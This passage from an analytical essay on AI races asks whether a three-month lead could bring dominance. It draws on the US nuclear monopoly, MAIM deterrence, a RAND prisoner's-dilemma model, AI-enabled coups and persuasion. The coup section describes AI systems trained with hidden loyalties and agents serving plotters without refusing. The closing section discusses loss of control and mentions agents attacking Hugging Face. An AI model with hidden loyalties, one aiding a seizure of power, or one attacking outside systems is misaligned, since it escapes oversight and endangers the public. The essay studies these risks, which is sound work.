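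The leader would also have to keep its rival from stealing the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels, on which AI companies are at about level two or three and only level five would reliably stop the best-resourced states. They doubt that a company could reach level four or five within a few months.

None of this rules out an invention that nobody has thought of. Rendall and colleagues compare people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a good reason not to call dominance impossible, but it is no evidence of whether the invention would arrive within three months.

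### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest historical precedent is the US monopoly on the atomic bomb, which lasted 49 months, from the first US test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. That is about 16 times as long as a three-month lead.

For most of that time, the United States had few bombs. It had two at the end of 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, about 50 in 1948 and about 170 in 1949. They were also hard to deliver. In 1948, the air force had only about 30 bombers that could carry them, all based in New Mexico. Each bomb weighed more than four tonnes, and a team of 39 needed two days to assemble one. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin that summer, the United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but none could carry an atomic bomb.

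Military planners doubted that the bombs would be enough. In May 1949, a committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe.

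Some people wanted to use the American nuclear monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of the bomb, and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking first. President Truman rejected preventive war. In 1946 his government offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere, but the Soviet Union refused.

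When only the United States had nuclear weapons, several obstacles discouraged it from attacking the Soviet Union, and historians can't test which mattered most. The United States lacked the bombs to win quickly, and the Soviet army could have taken Western Europe in retaliation. The American public had just been through a world war, and many officials thought a surprise attack would be monstrous. They also thought they had more time. In the summer of 1949, the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb.

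The American nuclear monopoly did bring influence. According to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, the bomb gave the United States unparalleled power abroad, but the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than ever. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even.

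In some ways, a leader in AI would have an easier task than Truman had. Engineers had to produce plutonium slowly and build each bomb separately, whereas a developer can run as many copies of an agent as its chips allow. The agents could also work on delivery, intelligence and defence at the same time. A government that would never have bombed Moscow might be tempted by a cyberattack that killed few people. It might also be less patient if it believed its lead would last only three months rather than years.

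In other ways, the task would be harder. During the American nuclear monopoly, the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but China and Russia have them now. Everyone also knew after Hiroshima that the bomb worked, while a leader in AI would have to risk its own cities on an attack that nobody had ever tried.

### Would rivals wait?

The American nuclear monopoly is also a poor guide to how rivals would behave, because the Soviet Union could not have attacked the factories that made American bombs, whereas China could attack American data centres. Katzke and Futerman argue that rivals who can spy on the leading project can keep up with it, while those who can't may attack it because they would have no other way to avoid being dominated.

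The leader escapes this dilemma only if its rivals don't understand what superintelligence would mean, if it can hide its progress, or if they think they are likely to win themselves. Katzke and Futerman consider hiding unlikely to work, since rivals can watch a project's energy use, supply chains and staff. Rivals that expected to win would have to be very close behind, leaving the leader no time to spare for safety. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race in which players who had fallen behind regularly started military conflicts.

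Rendall and colleagues are less sure that rivals would start a war. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may fail to stop the leading project, and it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and think a rival might take a similar risk if it could see an intelligence explosion under way. A race could also make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces many of the world's advanced chips.

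Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a proposal on this danger in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. No state would try to build superintelligence for itself if every state expected its rivals to respond by secretly sabotaging the project, then launching open cyberattacks on it, and as a last resort bombing its data centres.

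The analogy has several weaknesses, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain:

- **It may not last.** Bombing a data centre does not stop algorithms and chips from improving. Developers may eventually be able to train dangerous models without large data centres.
- **It could become more violent.** If AI makes networks much harder to attack, the only threats left will be military ones.
- **It depends on shared beliefs.** A state has to know which projects its rivals consider intolerable. A rival that wrongly believed a data centre was training a superintelligence might fire missiles at it.

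Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still don't reject deterrence, because an uncontrolled race also raises the risk of nuclear war. Other critics are more sceptical, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who titled their 2025 reply *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

A three-month lead is especially difficult for MAIM because a rival would have only weeks to notice that the leader was pulling away, decide that this was dangerous and act. But a temporary setback could be enough to erase the lead. Most very large data centres take more than a year to build, so destroying one could delay the leader by more than three months, unless it had enough computing power elsewhere.

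Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, considers how the leader could avoid an attack. It could protect or hide its data centres, threaten to retaliate, or offer rivals a reason to wait, such as access to the technology. Threats work badly against sabotage, because the leader may not know who was responsible. Mueller also stresses that governments act on what they believe about AI. Even if Fearon is right that a disarming strike is a fantasy, a government that believes one is possible may attack.

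Bargaining would require each side to check what the other was doing. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from ordinary uses of AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same volume as Mueller, think military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would need to see each country's military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for instance with special hardware or watermarks. Aschenbrenner thinks any treaty would be unstable in a close race, because a country could break it and reach superintelligence before the others reacted.

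### Why a bigger prize makes restraint harder

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), uses a simple game to work out when two countries would hold back. Each country chooses careful or accelerated development without knowing the other's choice. The country that gets AGI first gains A, and the other gains a smaller amount, B. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the extra risk of disaster.

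If both countries make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. Accelerating while the other country is careful pays off if:

**(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c**

The left side is the extra chance of coming first multiplied by the value of coming first. The table shows what a country can expect from each choice if, for example, A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3.

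| | The other country is careful | The other country accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 70 | 58 − c |
| **Accelerate** | 82 − c | 70 − c |

In this example, the left side of the condition is 0.2 × 60 = 12. If c is 5, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. Each ends up with 65 instead of the 70 it would have had if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a promise to hold back is unreliable because each side gains by breaking it.

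If c is 20, a country that accelerates alone gets 62 instead of 70, so neither wants to go first. But if one expects the other to accelerate, it will accelerate too, because it then gets 50 instead of 38. This is a coordination game, in which the countries can hold back if they trust each other. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and think it describes the race to superintelligence, because they consider the dangers so large.

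Suppose the countries come to believe that the first AGI brings permanent dominance, and A rises to 200. The left side becomes 0.2 × 160 = 32, which is more than 20, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. The belief that a short lead lasts forever can therefore cause a race even if the belief is false. But it may also make the dangers look larger, because c rises along with A if losing control of such a powerful system would be a catastrophe.

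Abraham and colleagues also consider a game that continues for many rounds until somebody develops AGI. If p is the chance that nobody does so in a given round, both countries can keep to careful development only if its ordinary benefits in each round exceed those of accelerating alone by at least:

**((1 − p) ÷ p) × ((0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c)**

With A at 200 and c at 20, the second part is 12. Careful development then has to yield about 1.3 more per round if the chance of AGI in each round is 10 percent, and 12 more if the chance is 50 percent. Cooperation therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, which is also when a lead of a few months would start to matter.

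The game is a simplification in which both countries are equally strong, have the same information, and cannot attack each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country's choice affects what its rival believes, so a country that races may lead its rival to race too. They argued in 2025 that the United States and China were not yet in a real race to AGI, because governments had invested relatively little in the most advanced systems and many of the best models were open to everyone.

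### Seizing power at home

A lead too small to defeat China might still be large enough to overthrow a government. Someone who wants to take over a country normally needs thousands of people to cooperate, and soldiers, officials and engineers can refuse. AI agents could do much of their work and might never refuse.

In the 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe three ways AI could help a few people seize power. A head of government or of a company could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to that person. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into systems that the army and other institutions later adopt. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

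A short lead matters most to plotters who rely on exclusive access to advanced AI. A developer that used a new model internally for three months would have abilities that the government lacked, perhaps without the government knowing. Those months could be enough, because a successful coup often takes only days once the plotters have convinced others that they have won. Using AI systems with hidden loyalties would take longer, since the army has to adopt the systems first, but it wouldn't require a lead at the moment of the coup.

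Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States might lose its democracy even if it won a race to superintelligence meant to protect it. If superintelligence could overpower foreign armies, the few people who controlled it would also have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country. Racing would make this worse, because a rushed and secret project leaves little room for democratic oversight.

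Plotters would still face serious obstacles. AI agents can't occupy a parliament, and there are not yet enough capable robots to replace an army. The government could cut off the power to a data centre if it realised in time what was happening. Rival companies are often only weeks behind, and their agents could help defend the state. These obstacles would matter less to a president or general, who already commands soldiers, than to the head of an AI company.

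Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers ban such uses in their rules, have outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and avoid giving any small group sole access to the most powerful systems. These precautions would also have to cover unreleased models.

A group that took over the United States would also control its nuclear weapons, but it would face the same foreign deterrents as the government it replaced.

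### Persuading people instead of defeating them

The leader might not need force if its AI could persuade people to hand over power. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Three million agents, each holding six ten-minute conversations an hour, could speak to 160 million people, roughly the number who vote in an American presidential election, in about nine hours. The difficulty would be getting people to listen. Voters could hang up, and other parties would have persuasive AI too, perhaps only a few weeks behind the leader's.

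Persuading someone to make a donation is also much easier than persuading a government to give up power. Elections are held on fixed dates, so there might be no important election during a three-month lead. Persuasion is more likely to help the company in the lead indirectly, for example by convincing regulators not to intervene or an engineer at a rival company to share a secret, and a few such conversations could achieve more than millions of calls to voters.

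### Who would control the lead?

All these routes assume that the leader's AI does what the leader wants. Katzke and Futerman argue that this is least likely when a short lead would be decisive. To overpower both foreign armies and rival AI systems, the leader's AI would have to improve extremely quickly, leaving little time to develop new ways of controlling it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise see an intelligence explosion as a reason to doubt that any country would become dominant, because it raises the chance that nobody controls the result. This worry is no longer only theoretical, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

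A three-month lead would give a careful developer little time to check that it can trust its systems. Aschenbrenner thinks developers might have to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, which is twice as long as the lead.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of why a government might go ahead anyway. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. Suppose it also considers these two outcomes equally bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will build superintelligence, even though losing control could cause human extinction.

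A leader that did keep control might choose not to dominate anyone, as Truman did, but its rivals would be unlikely to count on this because prominent Americans describe the goal as military superiority. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's hope that such superiority could lead to an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. To reassure China, the United States would have to let Chinese inspectors see enough of its AI projects to judge their purpose, and the inspectors might learn enough to help China catch up.
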